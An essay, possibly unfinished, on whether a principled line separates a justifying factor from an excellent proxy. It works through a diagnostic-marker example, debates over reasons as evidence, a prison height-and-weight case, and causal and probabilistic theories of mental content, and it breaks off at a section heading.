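# Is there a principled line between a justifying factor and an excellent proxy for it?

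## Justifying factors, proxies and tracking

A justifying factor is a fact that makes a decision right or warranted. A proxy is a different fact that correlates with the justifying factor and can stand in for it. For example, lenders use credit scores as a proxy for whether an applicant can repay, and universities use school grades as a proxy for whether an applicant can manage the course. If the factor and the proxy often diverge, it is fairly easy to find out which one a decision depends on by looking at the cases where they do. If they almost never diverge, there may be few or no such cases, and it becomes unclear what it means for a decision to depend on one rather than the other.

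Philosophers have approached the problem in several ways. The theory of reasons covers what it takes for a fact to justify an action, and for a person to act on that fact. Epistemology, the theory of knowledge, contributes the idea that a belief can track the truth. The theory of mental content covers how a state of mind comes to be about one thing rather than another that regularly accompanies it.

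### The antibiotic example

The fact that a patient has a bacterial infection (F) justifies giving antibiotics, because antibiotics work against bacteria and not against viruses. A doctor cannot observe F at the bedside, and a culture takes time to grow, so the doctor measures a substance in the blood whose level tends to rise during a bacterial infection. P is the fact that this marker is positive.

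Suppose, using invented figures, that one hospital admits 1,000 patients, 300 of whom have a bacterial infection. The marker is positive in 297 of these and in 7 of the other 700, so it matches infection status in 297 + 693 = 990 cases. A second hospital also admits 1,000 patients, 300 with bacterial infections, but a viral illness makes the marker positive in 350 of the other 700. The marker now matches infection status in 297 + 350 = 647 cases.

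| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, marker positive | 297 | 297 |
| Infected, marker negative | 3 | 3 |
| Uninfected, marker positive | 7 | 350 |
| Uninfected, marker negative | 693 | 350 |
| Marker agrees with infection | 990 | 647 |

A doctor who prescribes exactly when the marker is positive treats 304 patients at the first hospital, and 297 of them need the drug. The same habit at the second hospital means treating 647 patients, more than half of whom gain nothing from it. (That 647 is also the number of agreements is an accident of the figures.)

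Verdicts can have high raw agreement with a factor without depending on it. A doctor who never gave antibiotics would match the presence or absence of infection in 700 cases at either hospital, and so would do better at the second hospital than a colleague who relied on the marker. But this doctor's verdicts are the same for every patient, and they are right 700 times only because most patients have no bacterial infection.

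Real markers are much less accurate than the one at the first hospital. Procalcitonin, which the body produces in larger amounts during bacterial infection, is among the best studied. *Diagnostic value of procalcitonin* (Lin, Zhou et al., 2025) reviewed 18 trials with 3,174 adult patients. At the cutoff most of the trials used, the marker detected 49% of bacterial infections and correctly ruled out bacterial infection in 80% of viral cases, with wide margins of error on both figures. At those rates, it would correctly classify about 707 of the invented hospital's 300 infected and 700 uninfected patients, only seven more than a doctor would get right by never prescribing. The trials also could not compare procalcitonin with infection directly. They compared it with cultures, antigen tests and genetic tests, which Lin and colleagues warn often fail to find the organism.

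Real hospitals have faced the second hospital's problem too. During the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors had to decide which patients also had a bacterial infection. C-reactive protein, a commonly used blood marker, was little help because COVID-19 itself often raises it. In *The cost-effectiveness of procalcitonin for guiding antibiotic prescribing*, Webb, Howdon and colleagues (2024) describe how many British hospitals turned to procalcitonin in the first wave, although national guidelines advised against using it to guide antibiotics in pneumonia. But inflammation without infection can change procalcitonin levels, according to the review *Procalcitonin-Guided Antimicrobial Therapy*.

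### Excellent proxies, counterfactuals and ranges

An excellent proxy is one that has agreed with the factor in nearly all the cases met so far, so its excellence depends on which cases those are. The marker is an excellent proxy for someone who has worked only at the first hospital, but it would stop being one for that person after a month at the second, even though the marker's chemistry had not changed. A very good record of agreement can still leave out the circumstances in which the factor and the proxy disagree.

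Going beyond the record requires counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have been so if things had been different, such as "if this patient had not had a bacterial infection, the doctor would not have prescribed". A common way to assess them is to consider what happens in the possible worlds, or complete ways things might have been, that are closest to the actual one. Robert Nozick used counterfactuals to build an account of knowledge. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his account holds that a person knows something is true only if they would not believe it if it were not true, and would believe it if it were. Nozick called this tracking the truth.

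The notion of tracking carries over from beliefs to decisions. A decider is anything that issues verdicts, such as a doctor, a committee or a computer program. To track a factor, a decider must at least issue verdicts that vary with it. The doctor who never prescribes fails this minimal test, despite being right about 700 patients in 1,000. What tracking requires beyond variation of the right sort is disputed.

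Even the simple conditions leave open which alternatives count. Suppose a patient at the first hospital has a bacterial infection and a positive marker, and receives antibiotics from a doctor who goes by the marker. The doctor would have withheld them if the closest alternative without the bacterial infection is one where the patient has a slight cold that doesn't affect the marker, but not if it is one where the patient has caught the virus from the second hospital and the marker has gone up.

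The counterfactual range, R, is the set of actual and possible situations over which we compare a decider's verdicts with the factor. If R contains only the first hospital's patients, the verdicts of the doctor who goes by the marker match infection in 99% of cases. If R also includes the second hospital's patients, the figure drops to 1,637 in 2,000, or about 82%. R can also include situations that never occur, such as an outbreak that no hospital has yet seen or a faulty batch of test kits. A decider is robust over a stated range if its verdicts continue to agree with the factor throughout that range, so calling a decider robust means little until R is specified.

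### Inner representations

The doctor reads the blood test, forms an inner representation, and then writes the prescription. An inner representation is a state inside a decider that is about something else, as the firing of certain neurons might stand for a dog. Such states differ from natural signs. Smoke means fire, and the rings in a stump mean the age of the tree, only in the sense that, under the right background conditions, one does not occur without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrasts this natural meaning, which cannot be false, with the meaning of sentences and thoughts, which can. Many philosophers go further and regard the capacity for error as essential to representation, according to the same encyclopedia's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004).

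In the antibiotic example, 7 patients at the first hospital have a positive marker but no bacterial infection. A doctor sees each result, enters a certain inner state and prescribes. That state is false in all 7 cases if it represents infection. If it represents a positive marker, it is true, and the mistake lies in treating people on that basis. The test results and prescriptions are the same on both readings, so something else would have to settle which is correct. On causal theories of content, the answer depends on what causes the state, but ordinarily both the infection and the raised marker help cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on these theories finds no agreed method of separating the causes that determine what a state is about from those that do not.

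### A question about facts and a question about deciders

Discussions of proxies often conflate two questions. The first is whether facts divide into those that justify a decision and those that merely indicate that it is justified. Infection seems to justify giving antibiotics, while the marker seems only to indicate that they are justified. If a drug lowered the marker without affecting the bacteria, the patient would still need antibiotics, whereas a healthy volunteer injected with the marker would not need them.

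A justifying fact is usually called a "normative reason". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) explains this as a reason that favours an action, makes a case for it, or helps justify it. Most philosophers take such reasons to be facts. Kearns and Star, in *Reasons as Evidence* (2009), hold that a fact is a reason if and only if it is evidence that one ought to do something, so they would also count a proxy as a reason when it provides such evidence.

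The other question is whether deciders divide into those that track F and those that track P. The relevant notion is the motivating reason, the consideration that guides someone in acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reasons contrasts this with a reason in favour of the act, using the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. One reason in favour of the tax is that it will reduce child obesity, and this may also be the minister's own reason. But a corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The case for the tax is equally strong either way, but the minister's motivating reason differs.

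The questions are easy to confuse because English uses the single word "reason" for both what favours a prescription and what led the doctor to write it. They are easier to separate in the example of the minister, because obesity and a husband's profits are so different that we can easily imagine a tax that would serve only one of them. An excellent proxy is harder to separate from the factor it stands for, because the two nearly always occur together. Two doctors at the first hospital might prescribe antibiotics for the same 304 patients. One has learned the rule "positive marker, antibiotics" and never thinks about bacteria. The other wants to know whether the patient has a bacterial infection, and relies on the marker as the best sign available. Their records match in all 1,000 cases, including the 10 in which the marker misleads. Many people would say that only the second doctor responds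 to infection, but it is much less obvious what makes this true, if it is true.

Settling which facts justify an action does not settle which facts a person is responding to. Someone could be sure that infection alone justifies antibiotics and still hold that doctors only ever respond to test results and symptoms. Someone who followed Kearns and Star in counting the positive marker as a reason in its own right could still ask which of the two reasons a given doctor was responding to, because a raised marker and a bacterial infection are different facts even if both are reasons.

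The question about deciders arises in practice for large language models. Tests of a model's ethics usually score whether its answers are acceptable. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports an argument by Haas and colleagues, who call this moral performance and distinguish it from moral competence, the capacity to give acceptable answers for morally appropriate reasons. They warn of a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments underneath. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that critics have overstated the empirical evidence against the models. When frontier models wrote marking schemes for moral analyses of particular cases, the schemes covered 83 to 89% of the considerations in schemes written by people, and contained more than twice as many distinct relevant considerations. This is good evidence that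 the models can pick out morally relevant facts, but it doesn't show whether their verdicts depend on those facts or on features of the text that usually accompany them.

There are four main answers to the question about deciders. The most sceptical is that there is no line, because every inner state responds only to proxies. It starts from what Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, call the distality problem, which is how to explain that a belief can be about a distant cause, such as a dog, when nearer causes, such as a state of the retina, always come in between. A more permissive answer is that tracking a factor is robustness, so that a doctor tracks infection if the doctor's verdicts would still agree with it across a wide enough range of counterfactual situations. The third answer comes from teleosemantics, the family of theories on which an inner state represents what it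 has the function of responding to or guiding action towards. These theories base the line on the state's function and on the history of selection or learning that gave it that function. The fourth answer is that the line depends on how the decider treats the proxy. On this view, a doctor tracks infection by using the marker as evidence of infection and being ready to set it aside on learning that the two no longer go together.

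## Whether the facts divide into what justifies and what only indicates

All four answers assume that infection justifies a prescription and that a raised marker only indicates that the prescription is justified. The title of a short paper by David McNaughton and Piers Rawling, *The making/evidential reason distinction* (2011), names these two roles. A making reason is a fact that helps make an act right, while an evidential reason is a fact that indicates that the act is right. If facts don't divide this way, there is no basis for calling infection the justifying factor and the marker its proxy.

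### Making an act right and indicating that it is right

We can test for the difference with the word "because". Whiting, in *Right in Some Respects*, describes Ananya, who leaves a building when the fire alarm sounds. She treats the alarm as a reason, and would cite it if someone challenged her. But if leaving avoids harm, it is not because the alarm is sounding. Perhaps pain is what fundamentally counts against eating a poisoned meal, but the meal would cause pain because of the poison, so the poison is part of the explanation. Similarly, antibiotics help a patient because there are bacteria to kill, not because a blood test was positive.

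Relying on an indicator does not turn it into a justification. R. Eugene Bales made the general point in 1971 while defending act-utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right when no alternative would have better consequences. Critics had complained that nobody can work out all the consequences in time to act. Bales replied by distinguishing an account of right-making characteristics from a procedure for making decisions. The theory could be a correct account of what makes acts right, he argued, even if it were useless as a procedure. A hospital can likewise tell its doctors to go by the marker while holding that infection is what justifies the drug. Bales's distinction still allows the same fact to both justify and indicate. A person's pain often makes it right to help and also shows us that help is needed.

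To separate the roles, we can settle one fact and ask whether the other still makes a difference. Suppose, to keep things simple, that a patient ought to get antibiotics exactly when infected. At the first hospital, 3 of the 300 infected patients have a negative marker, and they need the drug just as much as the other 297. The 7 uninfected patients with a positive marker need it no more than the 693 with a negative one. So once we have settled whether a patient is infected, the marker adds nothing to the case for treatment. If we hold the marker fixed instead, infection still matters: among the 304 patients with a positive result, it separates the 297 who need the drug from the 7 who do not. (Screening off is the corresponding relation between probabilities.)

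The test needs care because a proxy can also matter for reasons unrelated to what it indicates. If an insurer paid for the drug only when a patient had a positive result, the result would affect the case for prescribing even after a culture had confirmed the infection. It would do so by making the drug affordable, rather than by indicating bacteria.

### The thesis that reasons are evidence

Kearns and Star equate reasons with evidence of what one ought to do, a thesis they proposed in *Reasons: Explanations or Evidence?* (2008) and argued for at greater length in *Reasons as Evidence*. They reject the idea that the only real reasons are making reasons, the facts that help make it true that one ought to act. They take evidence to be whatever raises the probability of a claim, and they measure a reason's strength by how probable it makes the claim that one ought to act.

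This implies that, at the first hospital, the marker and the infection are reasons of almost equal strength. Before any test, a patient there has a 30% chance of being someone who ought to get antibiotics. A positive marker raises the chance to about 98% (297 in 304), and confirming the infection raises it to 100%. At the second hospital, a positive marker raises the chance only to about 46% (297 in 647), so the marker is a much weaker reason there.

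*Reasons as Evidence* gives six arguments for the thesis. One is that we can call the wet ground a reason both to believe it is raining and to take an umbrella, and it would be odd to use one word for both if reasons for belief were evidence and reasons for action were something else. Another appeals to standard cases. If a friend's foot is stuck under the wheel of a car, his pain is both a reason to help and evidence that one ought to. A third is that the thesis gives a clear meaning to the idea that one reason is stronger than another, which philosophers who treat "counting in favour" as basic have trouble explaining.

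People use reasons to work out what they ought to do and to persuade one another, and Kearns and Star think it would be a miracle that this works if reasons were not evidence. They also argue for the converse, that evidence of what a person ought to do is always a reason. Otherwise, she could work out what she ought to do without knowing any reason to do it, which they find unattractive.

The status of proxies depends on that second direction, and the argument for it is weaker. A patient who takes a tablet on a trusted doctor's word, without asking what it is for, seems to know that there is a good reason to take it but not what the reason is. The remaining argument is that a fact is a reason if one normally ought to act in a certain way when facts like it obtain. A positive marker meets this condition at the first hospital, so anyone who thinks that markers only indicate will reject the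 condition.

### Objections and replies

The most popular objection uses a case of testimony in which a reliable newspaper reports that people are starving in Africa. The report is evidence that one ought to give money to Oxfam, but the starvation seems to be what makes giving right. In *Reasons as Evidence*, Kearns and Star reply that the report may create an obligation by itself, since a reader who ignores it may act immorally even if the newspaper got the story wrong. Logins (2022), in *The Evidence View*, objects that this begs the question, and asks whether every assertion in the day's newspaper also creates an obligation. The reply also looks much less plausible if the reader has learned that the report is false, since that reader surely need not give anything because of it.

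John Broome analyses reasons as explanations, or parts of explanations, of what one ought to do. He gives the example of a reliable book that says one ought to eat cabbage. The book is evidence that one ought to eat cabbage, he argues, but it does not help explain why. Kearns and Star (2013), in *Weighing Reasons*, reply that either the book's statement does help explain this, precisely because it is evidence, or it is a reason even though it explains nothing. They do not choose between the two.

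McNaughton and Rawling challenge the idea that advice can explain what one ought to do. As Brunero describes their challenge in *Reasons, Evidence, and Explanations*, we need to be able to distinguish a God who reliably reports independent truths about what people ought to do from a God whose commands make it true that they ought to do it. If reliable advice also explains what one ought to do, it is hard to see how the two differ. Kearns and Star replied in *On good advice* (2011). The other option in *Weighing Reasons*, that the book's statement is a reason but explains nothing, avoids the challenge. But it does so by accepting that some reasons explain what one ought to do while others only indicate it, which is the distinction McNaughton and Rawling wanted to keep.

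Brunero asks what would appear on God's list of the pros and cons of eating cabbage. If the list already includes the vegetable's nutrients and low calorie count, adding the book's recommendation seems to count them twice, or at best to be redundant. The same is true of the marker once infection is settled. Brunero concedes that the book's advice can feel like a reason because it helps someone decide what to eat, and so turns to evidence that doesn't help in this way. Suppose a reliable historian writes only that Abraham Lincoln had conclusive reason to avoid cabbage. This is excellent evidence that Lincoln ought to have avoided it, but it would be strange to call the historian's statement one of Lincoln's reasons.

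Logins cites a case from John Hawthorne and Ofra Magidor that counts against the idea that testimony seems not to be a reason only because it can be wrong. A hermit in a cave on the other side of the world knows that an apple is poisonous. Nobody can know something false, so the hermit's knowledge guarantees that the apple is poisonous, yet it still sounds wrong to call this knowledge a reason not to eat the apple.

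Logins also discusses Eva Schmidt's example of a student who wakes with a hangover and no memory of his biology exam. He finds a note from his father telling him to study, concludes that he ought to study, and infers that he ought to do his best in an exam. The fact that he ought to study is evidence that he ought to do his best, but it isn't a reason to do his best. The exam justifies the studying and not the reverse, though either can be evidence for the other. I find this the hardest of the cases for the thesis, because it doesn't involve a distant witness and the student uses the evidence to work out what to do.

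In *Weighing Explanations*, Kearns and Star acknowledge that audiences often share the critics' intuitions. They reply that people's judgements that something is no reason at all are often misleading, since a true statement can sound wrong just because it is odd to say. They also accept that their thesis counts enablers as reasons. An enabler is a condition that allows another fact to be a reason. For example, being able to keep a promise allows the promise to count as a reason. Learning that one can keep the promise makes it more probable that one ought to, but few people would list the ability among their reasons.

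Other objections concern reasons that are not evidence. In Brunero's example, you must choose between two films for a group of friends. Harold strongly prefers the second, which is some reason to choose it, but everyone else always hates the films he strongly prefers. His preference therefore lowers the probability that you ought to choose that film. Kearns and Star can say that it raises the probability relative to a body of evidence that leaves out Harold's record. Brunero answers that, relative to the same evidence, you would also have a weighty reason to defend Harold's taste in public, which you plainly do not have.

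Broome's objection about weighing is weaker. He points out that we weigh evidence for the claim that one ought to do something against evidence that the claim is false, which need not be evidence that one ought *not* to do it. Kearns and Star accept this and argue that reasons work the same way. If Stephen is in pain but indifferent to it, his indifference weakens the case for giving him painkillers without being a reason to withhold them.

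Part of the dispute depends on whether "ought" refers to what all the facts require or only to what the facts available to the person deciding require. While a culture is still growing, a positive marker helps make it true in the second sense that a doctor ought to prescribe. Schneider (2026), in *Reasons as Evidence and the Asymmetry Charge*, argues that the thesis fails in both senses. Decisive reasons guarantee that one ought to act, but even strong evidence that one ought to act can mislead. Tying "ought" to the available facts would remove this difference, but then each new piece of evidence would change the claim it was about. Schneider develops the argument for belief and expects it to extend to action. Even in the second sense, the marker matters only because of what it indicates about infection, and it stops mattering once a reliable culture shows whether the patient is infected.

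The critics have the stronger case on whether all evidence is a reason. But the distinction between what makes it true that one ought to do something and what only indicates it doesn't depend on who is right about the word "reason". Evidence that one ought to prescribe has to be evidence of something, and Kearns and Star themselves suggest that fundamental facts about welfare may ground claims about what one ought to do. Whiting counts Ananya's alarm as a reason because it is evidence of a respect in which leaving is right, but still distinguishes the alarm from that respect. The more serious threat to the distinction is that infection, like the marker, may turn out only to indicate what one ought to do.

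### Derivative and ultimate factors

Infection matters because of the suffering and danger it causes. If a patient would recover just as quickly and comfortably without antibiotics, the bacteria alone would be a poor reason to prescribe them. So once we know how much suffering and danger the drug would prevent, the infection adds nothing to the case for prescribing it, just as the marker added nothing once we knew whether the patient had an infection.

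Kearns and Star use this kind of regress to defend their thesis. In *Reasons as Evidence* they observe that starvation might be pleasant and harmless in some distant possible world, so even starvation only indicates that people are badly off. They later compare a minister's having taken a bribe with a newspaper's report that the minister ought to resign, and hold that the two facts differ only in how reliably they indicate that the minister ought to resign. Avoiding the regress by counting only ultimate factors as reasons would be drastic, because if pleasure were all that ultimately mattered, the fact that one had made a promise would never be a reason to keep it.

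A less drastic answer is that infection and the marker can both become redundant, as the test shows, but for different reasons. Infection is a derivative justifying factor because it causes the suffering, and the drug relieves the suffering by killing the bacteria. The marker rises because of the infection but contributes nothing to the benefit of treatment. Kearns and Star say that their opponents must explain how justification passes from welfare to something like healthiness but not to a book's advice. For infection, the explanation is causal, since removing the cause is a way of preventing the harm. It is less clear what the explanation would be where the connection is not causal, as with fairness or promises.

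The US Supreme Court's decision in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977) involved a chain of this sort. Alabama required its prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and to weigh at least 120 pounds, and it rejected Dianne Rawlinson because she weighed too little. Together the two requirements excluded about 41% of American women and less than 1% of men. The state argued that height and weight were related to strength, which guards needed, but it offered no evidence linking its minimums to the amount of strength the job required. The Court held that the requirements unlawfully discriminated against women. If strength really mattered, it said, the state could adopt and validate a test that measured strength directly. (In the same decision, the Court let Alabama keep women out of some guard posts in its maximum-security prisons for men.)

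A strength test would be a better proxy, but still a proxy. Validating an employment test generally means showing that its scores are related to performance on the job, so the scores matter only as evidence of that performance. Strength is a derivative factor because it can help a guard restrain a prisoner, whereas the score only indicates strength. Weight is harder to classify. Muscle is heavy, and a heavier guard may be harder to push over, so some of what a scale measures may contribute to the work directly.

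Alabama had relied only on guards' actual strength. Justice Rehnquist suggested in a concurring opinion that it might also have argued that guards need to *look* strong, because tall and heavy guards have a psychological effect on prisoners. On that argument, a guard's visible size would itself be a reason to hire the guard, not just a sign of strength. The same fact can therefore be a proxy under one justification and a justifying factor under another.

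We can distinguish the infection from its marker without knowing where the chain of justification ends, or whether it ends at all. Two doctors who disagree about whether pleasure or health is what ultimately matters can still agree that the bacteria, not the marker, do the damage. An endless chain does raise a worry, though. If infection justifies treatment only because of suffering, suffering only because of something else, and so on forever, there may be nothing that supplies the justification each factor passes down. Ending the chain would answer this worry. Utilitarians end it with welfare, and others end it with several things, such as avoiding harm, keeping promises and being fair.

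The regress does rule out talking about *the* justifying factor without saying which level is meant. Suppose a doctor gives antibiotics to every patient with a bacterial infection, including those who would recover just as well without them. The doctor's decisions perfectly match who has an infection, but not whose suffering the drugs would prevent.

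## The view that there is no line, because every inner state answers only to proxies

Even a doctor whose prescriptions match infection perfectly has no direct contact with the infection. The doctor reads a number on a printed report, and sees even that only through light from the page. On the most sceptical of the four answers, every decider is in this position, so nobody really tracks infection rather than some sign of it.

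### The regress argument

We can set out the worry as four premises and a conclusion.

1. The world affects a decider's verdicts only through the decider's inner states.
2. Nearby signals cause those inner states, and anything further away affects them only by affecting the signals.
3. Each signal is a different fact from whatever lies behind it, and can occur without it, so the signal is a proxy.
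4. A decider that responds to a fact only through a proxy tracks the proxy and not the fact.
5. So no decider tracks a justifying factor. Every decider tracks proxies.

The argument leads to a regress because it also applies to any better signal. If the doctor replaces the blood marker with a culture, the doctor still responds to a proxy, namely colonies on a dish. Colonies can fail to grow when the patient has an infection, and can grow from a contaminated sample when the patient has none.

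Many researchers would accept something close to the first three premises. *Representation in large language models* (2025) says that organisms gather information about their environment by forming "internal proxies" of its features and then processing them, and that we call these proxies representations.

The essay *Why Agent Foundations?* rejects the intuition that everything is an imperfect proxy. In its example, engineers want a device's stray radio signal to reveal nothing about the signals inside it. They first make the correlation between the two zero, but an adversary extracts information using more complicated statistics. If they instead make the mutual information zero, no adversary can learn anything from the radio signal, because mutual information measures everything that one signal reveals about another. The example shows that a definition can capture its target exactly. But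 the engineers would still have to take readings to find out whether the mutual information was zero, and those readings are signals in the sense of premise 3.

Premise 4 is much less obvious than the others. One could resist it by finding something that makes an inner state about the infection even though the marker comes between them. Causal theories of content look for this in the state's causes, and they face two well-known problems.

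### The disjunction problem

Suppose that an inner state occurs when a person sees a horse, and sometimes when they see a cow on a dark night. We would like to say that the state means "horse" and that, in the second case, the person has mistaken a cow for a horse. Boghossian's *Naturalizing Content* starts from the simplest causal theory, on which a mental symbol expresses whatever property causes it to occur. Since cows cause the symbol too, it would have to mean "horse or cow". It would then be true of the cow, and the person would have made no mistake. The same reasoning turns every error into a correct use of a broader concept. Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem (a disjunction is a statement of the form "this or that").

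An obvious repair is to count only what causes the state in good conditions, such as daylight at close range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal theories gives two of Fodor's objections. If only horses cause the state in daylight, it might mean "horse in daylight" and not "horse". Even if it means "horse" in daylight, we need a reason to think it still does at night, when cows also cause it.

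Statistical connections alone don't help draw the line. *Use and usability* (2026) points out that if a state represented everything it reliably correlates with, it would represent many things at once, leaving no basis for calling any of its occurrences a misrepresentation. By this standard, green leaves represent past sunlight. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the problem for machine learning, where noise or poor lighting might cause a horse to trigger the activation that usually occurs with dogs.

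The same problem arises for the doctor at the first hospital. The doctor's state is false in 7 cases if it means "infected", but true of all 304 patients who get the drug if it means "infected, or uninfected with a raised marker". So if we choose the reading on which the state is most often true, we will always prefer the disjunction, and it will follow that the doctor never misjudged anyone.

### The distality problem

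The distality problem is to explain why a state means "dog" and not "dog-shaped pattern on the retina". It arises for the other senses too. When a person hears a dog, for example, the state might instead mean the vibration of the eardrum or the movement of a small bone in the ear. Roche and Sober use time to distinguish this problem from the disjunction problem, in which the rival contents, such as "horse" and "horse or cow", are true at the same moment. In the distality problem, the rival contents concern earlier or later stages of a causal chain.

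Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* uses toads to draw a further distinction. Certain cells in a toad's midbrain respond to worms, and philosophers disagree about whether the cells' activity means "worm", "edible snack" or "small, long object moving lengthwise". On all three readings, the activity is about the thing in front of the toad. The distality problem is to explain how the activity can be about that thing at all.

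Specifying good viewing conditions doesn't settle whether a "dog" symbol means dogs or the retinal pattern they produce, because even in perfect daylight a dog affects the brain through the retina. Fodor's theory of content also faces this problem. He proposed that cows cause the "horse" symbol only because horses do, while horses would still cause it even if cows didn't. This asymmetry makes the symbol mean "horse". But suppose, unrealistically, that all dogs produce one retinal pattern. If the pattern stopped causing the "dog" symbol, dogs would stop causing it too. If dogs changed their appearance, they would no longer cause the symbol, but the pattern still would. The link from dogs therefore depends on the link from the pattern, but not vice versa, so by Fodor's theory the symbol should mean the pattern.

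Fodor replied that no single pattern is involved. Given enough background knowledge, almost any glimpse, smell or sound can lead someone to think of a cow. The list of possible signals would therefore be endless, and he denied that a basic symbol could mean such a list. Boghossian thinks this can be doubted but accepts it for the sake of argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a different difficulty that arises when there are many signals. If the look of dogs stops causing the symbol, dogs can still cause it by barking, and if dogs change, the look can still cause it. There may therefore be no basic link on which all the others depend.

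### Probabilities along a causal chain

Roche and Sober formulate the distality problem mathematically. They consider a chain of four events, which we can illustrate with the dog. Somebody leaves a gate open (Cd, the distal cause), a dog comes into view (X, the intended content), a certain pattern forms on the retina (Cp, the proximal cause), and the inner state occurs (B). Each event makes the later ones more likely. The pattern also screens off the dog from the state, meaning that once we know whether the pattern is present, learning whether there is a dog doesn't change the probability of the state.

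So the pattern raises the probability of the state more than the dog does. Let *a* be the probability of the state when the pattern is present, and *b* its probability when the pattern is absent. Let *p* be the overall probability of the pattern, and *q* its probability when there is a dog.

1. Because of the screening off, the dog affects the state only through the pattern, so Pr(B | X) = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.
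2. Without any information about dogs, Pr(B) = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.
3. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the increase due to the dog: Pr(B | X) − Pr(B) = (*q* − *p*)(*a* − *b*).
4. Since Pr(B | Cp) is just *a*, the increase due to the pattern is Pr(B | Cp) − Pr(B) = (1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*).
5. So the increase due to the dog equals the increase due to the pattern multiplied by (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*).

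Dogs make the pattern more likely, so *q* is greater than *p*. But dogs don't always produce the pattern, so *q* is less than 1. The fraction in step 5 is therefore between 0 and 1, so the dog raises the probability of the state by less than the pattern does. The same reasoning applies to the open gate.

In Roche and Sober's example, the state has a base rate of 0.237. Its probability is 0.421 given the far cause, 0.636 given the intended content, and 0.993 given the proximal cause. We can check the 0.636. The proximal cause has an overall probability of 0.151, which rises to 0.598 given the intended content. The fraction is therefore (0.598 − 0.151)/(1 − 0.151), or about 0.527. The proximal cause raises the probability of the state by 0.756, and 0.527 of that is about 0.398. Adding the base rate gives 0.635, which matches their figure to within rounding error.

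An excellent proxy narrows the gap without reversing it. At the first hospital, the doctor enters the state for every patient with a positive marker, so the state's probability is 1 given the marker and 297 in 300, or 0.99, given infection. If infection always raised the marker, the two probabilities would be equal. But as long as the marker screens off the infection, the state can never be more probable given infection than given the marker.

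### Theories that use only probabilities

The inequality matters because several theories determine a state's content by the strongest statistical connection. Roche and Sober examine what they call purely probabilistic causal theories, on which the content of a state depends only on which facts can cause it and the probabilities connecting them. They start with eight such theories, but two are equivalent, leaving seven.

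Roche and Sober's tests are lenient. A theory passes if at least one possible set of probabilities, however unrealistic, lets it give the intended content and exclude the rivals. Failing is therefore very damaging to a theory, and Roche and Sober call passing only "a minor victory".

| What makes X the content of the state | Can handle disjunction | Can handle distality |
|---|---|---|
| The state makes X certain | No | No |
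| X makes the state certain | Yes | No |
| X and the state make each other more likely | Yes | No |
| Given the state, X is more likely than any rival | No | Yes |
| The state is more likely given X than given any rival | Yes | No |
| The state raises the probability of X more than that of any rival | Yes | No |
| X raises the probability of the state more than any rival does | Yes | No |

Only one theory handles distality. It takes a state's content to be the fact that is most likely given that the state has occurred. In the example above, that is the intended content, at 0.676, followed by the far cause at 0.637 and the proximal cause at 0.632. The intended content can rank first because it is more common to begin with. But the theory cannot handle disjunction, since "horse or cow" can never be less likely than "horse". It would not help with the doctor either. Given the doctor's state,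 the probability of infection is about 98% and that of a positive marker is 100%, so the content would be the marker.

Combining theories doesn't solve the problem. Roche and Sober consider 120 hybrids that require a state to meet two or more of the conditions together, and another 120 that require it to meet at least one of two or more. None of the 240 handles both disjunction and distality. The one theory that can handle distality rules out "horse" in favour of the disjunction, and adding requirements doesn't change that. A hybrid that accepts any of several conditions also accepts the unwanted contents that meet just one of them. Roche and Sober also try replacing the measures of probability with the standard statistical measure of correlation, and then with mutual information, but the proximal cause still scores higher than the intended content.

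One odd variant handles both problems. It squares the probability of X given the state and subtracts the square of X's original probability. The state's content is the X with the highest result. In the example above, this gives 0.393 for the intended content and 0.377 for the proximal cause. Roche and Sober do not find the theory plausible, and ask why anyone should square the probabilities instead of cubing them.

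The variant also fails a stronger version of the disjunction test, in which each of the two confusable causes makes the state more likely. If horses and cows both make the state more likely, then the state also makes each of them more likely. The score for "horse or cow" is then the sum of their separate scores plus a further positive amount, so the disjunction always scores higher than either animal alone. The stronger test is closer to the original puzzle, because a cow on a dark night presumably makes the "horse" state more likely. In the probabilities that Roche and Sober use to show that theories can pass the ordinary test, the second cause makes the state *less* likely.

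### Faces and bees

Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, show that the same difficulty arises in neuroscience. Researchers usually take the fusiform face area to represent faces, because cells there fire strongly when a face is present. But activity in the thalamus, which relays visual signals to the cortex, comes between the face and the firing. If the firing represents whatever it is most closely correlated with, it should represent activity elsewhere in the brain rather than faces.

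Excluding brain states from the candidates would not be enough. We usually recognise faces by detecting things that look like faces, and we detect those things by detecting certain features, so each step towards the brain is likely to bring a connection at least as strong as the last. Artiga and Sebastián present this as plausible, whereas Roche and Sober prove a version of it for chains with screening off. Chris Eliasmith, whose theory is one of those under discussion, suggested excluding any cause that the brain's computations connect to the state. Artiga and Sebastián object that this would still allow external intermediaries such as light, and would wrongly exclude brain states that represent other states of the brain or body.

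Artiga and Sebastián also give the example of the dronefly, a harmless insect that predators avoid because it looks like a honeybee. Suppose that 40% of the insects a predator meets are bees and 60% are droneflies, and that each kind triggers the predator's warning state 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 insects, 240 bees and 360 droneflies will trigger the state. Droneflies therefore trigger it more often than bees do, yet the predator's behaviour makes sense only if the state means something like "bee" or "dangerous". They remark that, if relative numbers helped determine what an animal's state meant, we could change its meaning by killing some bees.

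The example also poses a problem for the sceptic, who might say that the state really represents a bee-like appearance, which all 600 insects share. Artiga and Sebastián allow that this may sound plausible for simple animals, but people who regularly mistake droneflies for bees can still think about bees. They conclude that statistical connections are probably the wrong way to determine content, and suggest looking at what a state has the function of representing.

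### Dennett's coin machine

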